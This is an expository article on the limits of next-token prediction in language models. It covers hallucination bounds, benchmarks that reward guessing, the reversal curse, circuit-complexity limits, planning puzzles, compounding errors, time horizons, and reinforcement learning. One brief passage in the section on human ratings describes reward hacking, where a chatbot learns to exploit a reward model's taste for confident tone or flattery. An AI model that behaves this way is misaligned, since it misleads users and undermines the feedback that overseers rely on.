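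A calibrated model will therefore write falsehoods on any subject where nobody could use the training data to tell true statements from false ones. If the model does no better than chance on the quiz, it gets half the questions wrong, and by the formula, its error rate when writing is close to 100 per cent. The argument applies to any method that fits a model to the probabilities of a body of text, not only to those that write one word at a time.

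### A thousand birthdays

Birthdays are a good example of facts without a pattern, since little else about a person reveals the date. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once. Under the rule Kalai and colleagues derive, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

The model may still get those 200 birthdays right, by memorising them. Their number is a way to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the text altogether. If we remove each of the 1,000 statements in turn and look for the same birthday in the other 999, we won't find it in 200 cases. So the next birthday somebody asks about should be new to the model about 200 times in 1,000. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the journal version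 of the paper, calls this the Good-Turing estimate, after the same Turing and Good whose smoothing method gave unseen words some probability.

For a new person the model can only guess, and 364 of 365 dates are wrong. The expected error rate is

$$\frac{200}{1000} \times \frac{364}{365} \approx 19.9\%.$$

The theorem itself allows for bad luck in the sample. With at least 99 per cent probability,

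$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where *N* is the number of training statements, *s* is the share of them whose fact appears only once, and |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, here 364. For *N* = 1,000 the third term is about 2.4, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this small example. With a billion statements and the same 20 per cent share, it guarantees an error rate of about 19 per cent for a perfectly calibrated model.

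The theorem also assumes that the right answers are random and unrelated to one another, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that people ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training text contains falsehoods or when a fact can have several wordings. They show that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that its calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. So the bound is about base models and doesn't apply directly to chatbots.

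A model that answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure also escapes the bound, because it isn't calibrated in the required sense. Pretraining discourages such answers. Suppose an obituary in the training text gives a person's birthday. A model with no information about the person does best by giving every date a probability of 1/365, for a loss of about 8.5 bits. If it put 99 per cent of its probability on "I don't know" and spread the rest over the dates, its loss would be about 15.2 bits. People who write down a birthday usually know it, so their text contains few admissions of ignorance.

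An optimal predictor of error-free text would not hallucinate about arbitrary facts, because it would assign the exact probability to every continuation, but training it would take a prohibitive amount of data. These hallucinations therefore come from both missing data and a training objective that favours spreading probability over several guesses rather than giving no answer.

Other false statements have simpler causes. Models repeat falsehoods from their training text, and some models are too weak for the task. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it can make errors when the next word depends on a word before those.

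### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that hallucination is inevitable, using computability theory rather than statistics. In outline, they number all possible question-answering programs and all the questions. They then define the right answer to question 1 as something other than program 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than program 2's answer, and so on. Every program therefore gets at least one question wrong.

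This is a standard kind of proof, and there is no reason to doubt its logic. But it applies to any computable system that answers questions, including a database or a program that only does sums, so it can't reveal a weakness specific to word prediction. It also doesn't show how often a system would be wrong on questions that people ask, because the right answers in the proof are defined only to make the programs on the list wrong.

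Kalai and colleagues respond with an example of a system that doesn't hallucinate. It has a calculator and a database of correct answers to a fixed set of questions, and it says "I don't know" to everything else. The two sides define hallucination differently. The computability argument seems to count any answer other than the right one, which would include "I don't know". Kalai's definition, which excludes refusals, is more useful because the difference between a refusal and a false answer matters a great deal to somebody asking about a drug dose. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, since models can abstain, although no model will ever answer every question correctly.

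### Tests that reward guessing

If post-training can teach a model to abstain, it is less clear why chatbots still make things up. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers measure progress. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model that is 30 per cent sure of an answer earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

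They propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and to take off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. A model whose chance of being right is *c* then earns an average of

$$c - (1 - c)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

points by answering, which is above zero only if *c* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, so a model that is 80 per cent sure would lose one point on average by answering. They want the established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few extra tests for hallucination would carry little weight next to leaderboards that reward guessing. The 2026 version in *Nature* puts the point in its title. There Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, name both next-word prediction and accuracy-based evaluations as sources of unwarranted guessing.

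Guessing is the best policy under ordinary marking. How much this explains about real chatbots depends on how strongly developers optimise for benchmarks marked this way, which can't be determined from the theory.

Current measurements do show that the amount of guessing varies enormously. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the benchmarking company launched in October 2026, asks factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The company defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't get right:

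$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published ones. The last row comes from an earlier edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which had easier questions.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Net score | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59 | about 5 | 54 | 11 |
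| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | about 22 | 46 | about 69 |
| GPT-5.5 (earlier edition) | 57 | about 37 | 20 | about 86 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but gives about four or five times as many wrong answers. The lowest hallucination rate in the October results is 4 per cent, for Gemini 4 Argon. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the lowest rate was 28 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was more than three times that. The questions have changed since then, so the comparison is rough, but the new questions are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

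A low rate can also mean that a model rarely answers. On the earlier questions, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of only 1 per cent for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The questions are hard and mostly chosen to test recall, so the rates do not estimate how often chatbots make things up in ordinary conversations.

All of these models were pretrained on text prediction, so pretraining can't explain the difference between 4 and 69 per cent. Later training or other design choices must explain most of it. This supports the claim that hallucination can be reduced without giving up the prediction objective. It also fits the argument about incentives, but it doesn't show that benchmarks cause any particular model to guess.

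Missing knowledge is also a smaller part of the problem than the birthday example suggests. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it when given the passage leading up to it, then asked about the fact in four different ways. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without a chain of thought they could not reliably recall about a quarter to a third of them.

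Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most visited. But it could recall only 63.3 per cent of the stored facts from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6 per cent from the most visited. Wikipedia is a favourable case, since developers are likely to train on it and other sites repeat much of its content. For obscure birthdays, the main problem is probably still that the model hasn't stored the fact. For better-known facts, a model may give a wrong answer even though it has stored the right one.

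### The reversal curse

The order of words can also make a stored fact hard to retrieve. Calderon gives the example of the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to answer where Oasis first played but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

Language models often fail to recall a fact in the reverse of the order in which they learned it, a problem Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. In their original experiment, they trained models on invented facts in one order, such as a name followed by a description, and then gave the description and asked for the name. The models often failed. Because the facts were invented, they couldn't have appeared in the other order elsewhere in the training data.

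*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the convenient labels "A is B" and "B is A" can mislead. A fair test has to use the inverse of the relation, so that "is the mother of" becomes "is the child of". "Paris is a city" can't be validly reversed to "A city is Paris", and a model that produced that sentence would be making a different mistake from the reversal curse.

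Next-token prediction makes the curse easy to understand. When a model trains on the sentence about Oasis, it learns to predict "Boardwalk" from the words before it, which include "Oasis". It never has to predict "Oasis" from "Boardwalk". In principle, the forward probabilities contain all the information it would need:

$$P(\text{Oasis} \mid \text{Boardwalk}) = \frac{P(\text{Boardwalk} \mid \text{Oasis})\,P(\text{Oasis})}{\sum_b P(\text{Boardwalk} \mid b)\,P(b)}$$

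But the sum runs over every band *b* that could have played there first, and training on that sentence does not teach the model to go through them all.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) lists more detailed explanations of the curse from earlier work: an asymmetry in the weights that arises during training, a bias in how models recall facts, or inconsistent and entangled representations of concepts. It also cites a finding that diffusion language models can break the curse because they learn to restore text from both directions. Calderon and colleagues mention further work that attributes the curse to the data, in which many facts appear mostly in one order.

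The remedies help to separate these causes. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two kinds of masked prediction. Both can reduce the curse, but only if the training makes the model predict the first item of the fact, such as "Oasis", as well as the second. Even then, the researchers found little sign that the model stores one fact it can use in both directions. The two directions looked more like separate entries, which would mean that masked training works by giving the model practice in both orders.

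The identity-bridge paper keeps ordinary next-token prediction and changes only the training data, adding examples that act as a regulariser. It reports that even a single-layer transformer can then learn to reverse facts. The objective is therefore a cause of the reversal curse when a fact appears in only one order, but changing the data may still prevent it.

In recent large models, the reversal curse is much weaker than its name suggests. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text, and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. Twelve of the 13 models tested did worse on reversed questions. With a chain of thought, GPT-5's gap shrank from about nine percentage points to two. Comparable figures for newer models don't seem to be available.

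When Calderon and colleagues offered a choice of answers, reversed questions were no harder for the models than direct ones. They conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. This doesn't quite follow, because a list of answers lets a model work forwards. If "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can recall where Oasis first played and check whether it was the Boardwalk. Coda-Forno's finding of separate entries is another reason for caution. A chain of thought could help in the same way, by letting the model name a few Manchester bands and recall where each started.

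## Limits of generating text one token at a time

Without a chain of thought, a model has to produce the first token of its answer immediately, and every later token has to follow from it. This format does not in itself rule out any text, though critics often see it as a basic flaw. By the chain rule of probability, a generator with the right next-token probabilities could write anything, including texts that take careful planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this argument the most tempting defence of next-token prediction.

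A generator that always picks the likeliest next token can miss the likeliest text. Suppose an answer begins with "Yes" 60 per cent of the time and "No" 40 per cent, and that "Yes" has ten equally likely continuations while "No" has only one. The generator picks "Yes" and produces an answer with a probability of 6 per cent, although the "No" answer has a probability of 40 per cent. This happens because of the rule for picking tokens; drawing them in proportion to their probabilities would give every answer its correct chance of appearing. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, instead describe the problem as the chain rule breaking down.

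The chain rule leaves open how much a real network can compute before each token, whether training finds the right probabilities, and what happens after a mistake.

### Computation before each token

A transformer puts every token through the same number of layers. A longer input gives each layer more positions to process but doesn't add layers. The network can therefore do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence.

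A problem is in the complexity class TC⁰ if circuits with a constant number of layers can solve it using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming its arithmetic precision grows at most logarithmically with input length.

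Deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros is in TC⁰, since a single majority gate does it. Following a ball under five cups through a long series of shuffles is probably not in TC⁰, because each shuffle acts on the result of the one before. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested transformers on chains of rearrangements like this and reports that, without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20 per cent, which is what guessing among five positions would give. Transformers without a chain of thought also seem unable to evaluate arithmetic expressions, according to *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), and *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives evidence that the same is true of checking whether two points in a network are connected.

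"Probably" is needed because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, though most researchers believe it is. If the two were equal, the cup problem would be in TC⁰.

A chain of thought makes the cup problem easy because the model writes down where the ball is after each shuffle, so each new token requires tracking only one more shuffle. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that this works for any computation. Their transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, using one token for each step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To take the next step, the transformer adds up all the moves to find the machine's place on the tape, looks up the last token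 that recorded a write there, and reads the symbol from it.

| Chain-of-thought tokens for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything that takes a Turing machine time proportional to *n*, such as the cups, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

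*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) explains why a very short chain of thought adds no computational power. With two possible tokens and log₂ *n* steps, there are only *n* possible chains, so a circuit can check them all at once and keep the one in which every token is right.

The content of the chain matters as well as its length. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that a transformer that outputs blank tokens instead of written steps stays within TC⁰. Blank tokens let it do more work in parallel, but they don't carry a result forward to the next step. Running the same layers several times does carry results forward and, under the usual conjectures, takes the transformer beyond TC⁰ without any written steps.

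These theorems are about whether any setting of a model's parameters can solve a problem. If no setting can, training can't find one, so the limits apply to learning too. The positive results don't necessarily apply to learning, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge, because training may never find a setting that works. Models mostly learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, which the theorems don't cover. A problem in TC⁰ can also still be hard to learn. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that transformers need written steps even for multiplication and for telling whether a string has an odd number of ones, both of which are in TC⁰.

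The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length. A network with enough layers could follow the ball through as many shuffles as people are likely to ask about. But even a long chain of thought may not be enough for the page of prime factors that Cao and Vempala describe, because nobody knows a polynomial-time method for factoring large numbers.

### A shortcut that blocks planning

In pretraining, a model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. Researchers call this teacher forcing, and it means that the model never has to continue from its own choices. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a small puzzle to show how this can go wrong. A path-star graph has a start node with several arms leading away from it. The model gets a shuffled list of the connections, the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. For example:

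- Connections: 3→9, 1→8, 7→5, 9→4, 7→3, 5→1
- Start: 7
- Goal: 8
- Correct path: 7, 5, 1, 8

The only hard part is choosing between 3 and 5, which is easy to do by working back from the goal, from 8 to 1 and from 1 to 5. In training, however, the model has already seen the correct 5 when it has to predict 1, so it only needs to find the connection that starts with 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his trainer's involuntary cues.

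Once the model has learned this lookup, it predicts the later nodes perfectly, and they provide no further training signal. It can then learn the backward search only from the first choice, which provides no signal for a partly correct search, because one wrong step leads to an arbitrary node. If the search has five steps with ten candidate operations each, only one of 100,000 combinations lowers the loss.

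The experiments matched this account. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with *d* arms, the models found the right path about one time in *d*, the rate expected from guessing. When given a random first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Mamba, a network that doesn't use attention, also failed. Yet even models trained from scratch could learn the task when they were trained to write the path backwards. The networks could therefore learn the search, but training on the forward order didn't teach it to them.

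Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with novels. A writer has to decide on the backstory that will resolve a conflict before writing the conflict, while a model trained on the finished book is given both before it has to predict the resolution. They haven't tested this, and the rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests the problem isn't universal.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed that standard training fails even on a graph with nine nodes, but found several small changes that let it succeed. One is to hide some of the earlier correct nodes at random during training. If the 5 is hidden, the model can predict 1 by working back from 8, which is part of the search it needs for the first choice. Frydenlund concludes that the puzzle is hard because it is so minimal that it has no smaller versions of the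 search to practise on. The changes worked less well as the graphs grew, so they don't give the model a general ability to search, but they do show that next-token training can learn the task. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) also calls the puzzle an extreme case. Ordinary text probably gives a model more partial practice than a path-star graph does.

### Predicting several tokens at once

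Another remedy is to give the network extra output layers that predict the second token ahead, the third, and so on. At node 7, the model then has to predict both 5 and 1. It hasn't seen the 5 yet, so it can't use the lookup to predict the 1.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on graphs with two arms and paths of five nodes. Models trained to predict two tokens reached 100 per cent accuracy with 500,000 examples, while those trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50 per cent however much data they used. All the models generated one token at a time when tested, so the difference came entirely from training. In a simplified two-layer network, the researchers saw that the first layer attended to the goal and the second found the node that leads to it.

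They also tried graphs that branch at every node, where the lookup is useless. Next-token training made some progress this time, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, so multi-token training does more than remove the shortcut. The table gives their accuracy figures for two other tasks. In Countdown, the model has to use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. In 3-SAT, it has to assign true or false to each variable so that every condition in a list holds.

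| Tokens predicted in training | Countdown (%) | 3-SAT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 28.2 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| 5 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| 7 | 64.9 | 87.5 |

The gain is large for 3-SAT and slight for Countdown. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) found that a two-token model scored 51.3 per cent on Blocksworld, a classic planning test, compared with 45.6 per cent for the ordinary model. With a different amount of training data, the scores were 79.3 and 77.9 per cent. In the experiments of *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, adding targets further ahead made models noticeably worse at predicting the next token. That paper's own method, in which the network predicts its next internal state, solved close to 100 per cent of path-star graphs.

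Some researchers let the network compute ahead without writing anything. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, feed its internal state back into it for several steps before it writes a token, and train those steps to match the tokens that follow. This beat ordinary training on mazes and Sudoku. However, Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves that a perfect next-token predictor can have an internal state whose error grows with every hidden step. In one of Hong's examples, the squared error is 1 after one step, 4.29 after eight and never more than 5.26, while in another it grows without limit. The error in the proof is in a part of the state that doesn't affect the next token, so it may be harmless, but the result means that a low loss on written tokens can't guarantee that long hidden computations are accurate.

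The survey by Wyatt and colleagues covers other alternatives, including diffusion models, which revise a whole block of text, and models that write a plan first. It also lists non-transformer networks such as Mamba as a way around next-token prediction. That seems wrong, since Mamba failed the path-star test when trained to predict the next token. Wyatt and colleagues also report that the middle layers of GPT-J, an ordinary next-token model, contain enough information to predict two or three tokens ahead. Next-token training can evidently produce some foresight, though not reliably.

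### Whether errors multiply

The best-known argument against generating text token by token is about mistakes. The computer scientist Yann LeCun presented it in 2023 in a talk with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token has a probability *e* of taking the output outside the set of correct answers, an output of *n* tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n.$$

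If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of error on each token, independent of the others, a 1,000-token output contains no errors about 37 per cent of the time. A 10,000-token output contains no errors about 0.0045 per cent of the time, or once in 22,000 attempts.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, that any one error makes the whole output wrong, and that the model never corrects its errors.

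For a given average error rate, fewer texts contain errors when the errors cluster. Suppose a model makes no errors in nine out of ten 10,000-token texts, and gets 1 per cent of the tokens wrong in the tenth. Its average error rate is 0.1 per cent, but 90 per cent of the texts are flawless.

Whether an error ruins the output depends on the task. In their formal version of the argument, Bachmann and Nagarajan assume a single correct response, which is reasonable for a long sum. But an essay has many acceptable versions, and writing "large" instead of "big" doesn't spoil it.

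Correcting errors also helps a great deal. If a model corrects nine out of ten, the rate of lasting errors falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, and the chance of a correct 10,000-token output rises from 0.0045 to 37 per cent. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that a separate program could also check each step and go back when it finds a mistake. This would not have helped their path-star models, which never learned to make the right first choice.

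What remains of LeCun's argument is a demanding condition. To stay equally reliable on outputs ten times as long, a model needs about a tenth of the rate of fatal, unrepaired errors. The same formula can also be read more optimistically. The number of steps a model can complete with probability *s* is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1 - e)},$$

so raising the accuracy of each step from 98 to 99 per cent doubles the length of task it can finish half the time, from about 34 steps to 69.

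### Long sums

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how error rates behave in practice by giving models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "river" is −42 and "table" is 17, the correct totals after those two words are −42 and −25. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so failures come from mistakes in carrying out the steps.

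Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Without a chain of thought, however, even the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per step, 86 per cent of runs would have had no mistakes by then. The models became less accurate as they went along, which is worse than the constant accuracy LeCun's formula assumes.

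To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When the record was fully correct, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As the researchers added more wrong totals, accuracy at that turn fell, even for larger models. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that it follows from the prediction objective, since the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes. Self-conditioning matters in tasks that can tolerate one error but not a growing number of them. It doesn't affect the chance of a flawless output, because it begins only after the first error.

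The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. One possible reason is that this training rewards success on the task instead of likely text. Another is that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers when thinking about a new turn. Removing the record also helped models that don't think first, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

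A chain of thought also let models do more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words each model could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written steps, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six.

| Model, with thinking | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

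If GPT-5's errors were independent and equally likely at each step, its result would imply an error rate of about 0.01 per cent per step. The models tested are from 2025, and long sums are much simpler than most real work. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures performance on more realistic tasks, mostly in software. It times skilled people on each task and estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. A three-hour horizon means three hours of human work, however long the model takes.

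The table's values for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). The last column applies LeCun's formula to these values, with minutes of human work in place of tokens.

| Model | 50 per cent time horizon | Implied rate of fatal errors per minute of human work |
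|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 18% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 214 minutes | 0.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | at least 16 hours | at most 0.07% |

All three models write one token at a time. An agent doing work that would take a person 16 hours probably writes well over 10,000 tokens, and to succeed half the time it would need a fatal error rate below 0.007 per cent per token. LeCun's formula allows for such a low rate, but his conclusion depended on error rates staying too high for long outputs, and they have fallen a great deal.

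The exact figures are less certain than the trend. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. GPT-5's could then be as low as 171 minutes. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it doesn't seem to have published a time horizon for the newest models.

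Success half the time is also a low standard for work that nobody checks. METR also reports horizons at 80 per cent reliability, which are shorter. If fatal errors occurred at a constant rate, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent one, or 69 minutes for GPT-5. The real ratio can differ because some tasks are much harder for a model than others that take people just as long.

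Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing vary. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's earlier finding that it doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated that the 80 per cent horizon doubled every 4.2 months. None of these estimates separates the effect of better token prediction from the effects of reinforcement learning and tools.

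## What reinforcement learning and tools change

Today's leading chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and many can also run programs and search the web. A limit that follows from predicting existing text might therefore not apply to them. Whether it does depends on how much this later training can add to what the base model already learned.

### Training for reward

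For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, pretraining minimises −log π(*y* | *x*), averaged over texts in the training data, where π is the model's probability. Reinforcement learning usually maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \,\right].$$

Here *r* is the reward and π₀ is the model before this stage. The second term penalizes departures from π₀, with weight β. Some developers leave this penalty out.

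In reinforcement learning, the training objective is an average over answers the model produces, with higher-reward answers counting for more. Otherwise, it is more similar to training by next-token prediction than it looks. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as guess-and-check, in which the model guesses, a reward function scores the guesses, and the model then trains on them by next-token prediction, with each guess weighted by its reward.

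The best possible solution to the penalised objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *e*^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1. A model that was right 1 per cent of the time would then be right 99.6 per cent of the time. But if its chance of being right was one in a billion, it would still be only about 0.002 per cent.

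In principle, the model before reinforcement learning only loosely limits the model after it, because a transformer never gives a continuation a probability of exactly zero. The limit is tighter in practice because training can reward only the answers that the model produces. If the model tries each problem eight times, it will almost never produce a correct answer that has a one-in-a-thousand chance on each try.

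### Human ratings and automatic checkers

For most conversation, the reward comes from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. A common formula is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

so a lead of one point means that people should prefer *A* about 73 per cent of the time. The chatbot then trains to get high scores from this network. The scores reflect what raters liked, which may include a confident tone or a flattering remark, and a model can learn to exploit the difference. Researchers call this reward hacking.

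In mathematics and programming, a program can score a model's answers, giving a 1 if the final answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and a 0 otherwise. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Flattery can't raise the score, but a correct answer reached through bad reasoning still gets a 1.

Bender and Koller argue that a model can't learn to run programs from their code alone. A model whose code has to pass tests during training also gets information about what programs do, although it may learn only whether the code passed each test. Their premise that the training data contain only form is therefore false for such a model.

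### The case that nothing new is learned

The most influential argument that RLVR adds no abilities uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A base model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has about a 92 per cent chance of finding a correct answer within 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 80 per cent is very useful, but the model could already solve the problem.

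Pass@k can also fall while ordinary accuracy rises. The table shows invented figures for a model with two problems, before and after training.

| | Problem A (%) | Problem B (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, 1 attempt | 40 | 1 | 20.5 |
| After, 1 attempt | 90 | 0.01 | 45.0 |
| Before, 256 attempts | about 100 | 92.4 | 96.2 |
| After, 256 attempts | about 100 | 2.5 | 51.3 |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The mathematics models were Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. With one attempt, the models always did better after RLVR, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark,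 the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more problems within 128 attempts than the RLVR-trained version. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell.

A model with enough attempts could get a mathematics answer right by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. The base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems from a school mathematics test. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, since code rarely passes a full set of tests by chance.

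Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. The answers had low perplexity, and they concluded that the base model could have written them. This is weaker evidence than the pass@k results, because it comes from two problems and because an average over tokens can hide a few very unlikely choices. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, of which the base model gives 20 a probability of 1 per cent each and the rest a probability of almost 1. The perplexity is only about 1.1, but the base model would write that answer about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts.

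Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, expanded the range of problems a model could solve. In distillation, a small model trains on reasoning written by a stronger one. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two were given. Distillation is still next-token prediction, but on better text, so the new abilities in these experiments came from the prediction objective.

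### Why pass@k can mislead

The ideal solution above can't explain a fall in pass@k, since it multiplies the odds of every correct answer by the same factor. The fall must come from real training, which samples a handful of attempts per problem and reinforces whichever correct answers turn up, so common solutions crowd out rare ones. Yue and colleagues found that raising the temperature, to make the trained model's answers as varied as the base model's, recovered only part of the loss. Adding a small penalty for departing from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

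*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard training is bound to give poor results on pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a small increase in *p* raises pass@*k* by *k*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) times as much. For *k* = 256, that factor is about 200 when *p* is 0.1 per cent, but practically zero when *p* is one in eight. When training uses eight attempts per problem, one success already suggests that *p* is about one in eight. Further training on that problem can then hardly improve pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied.

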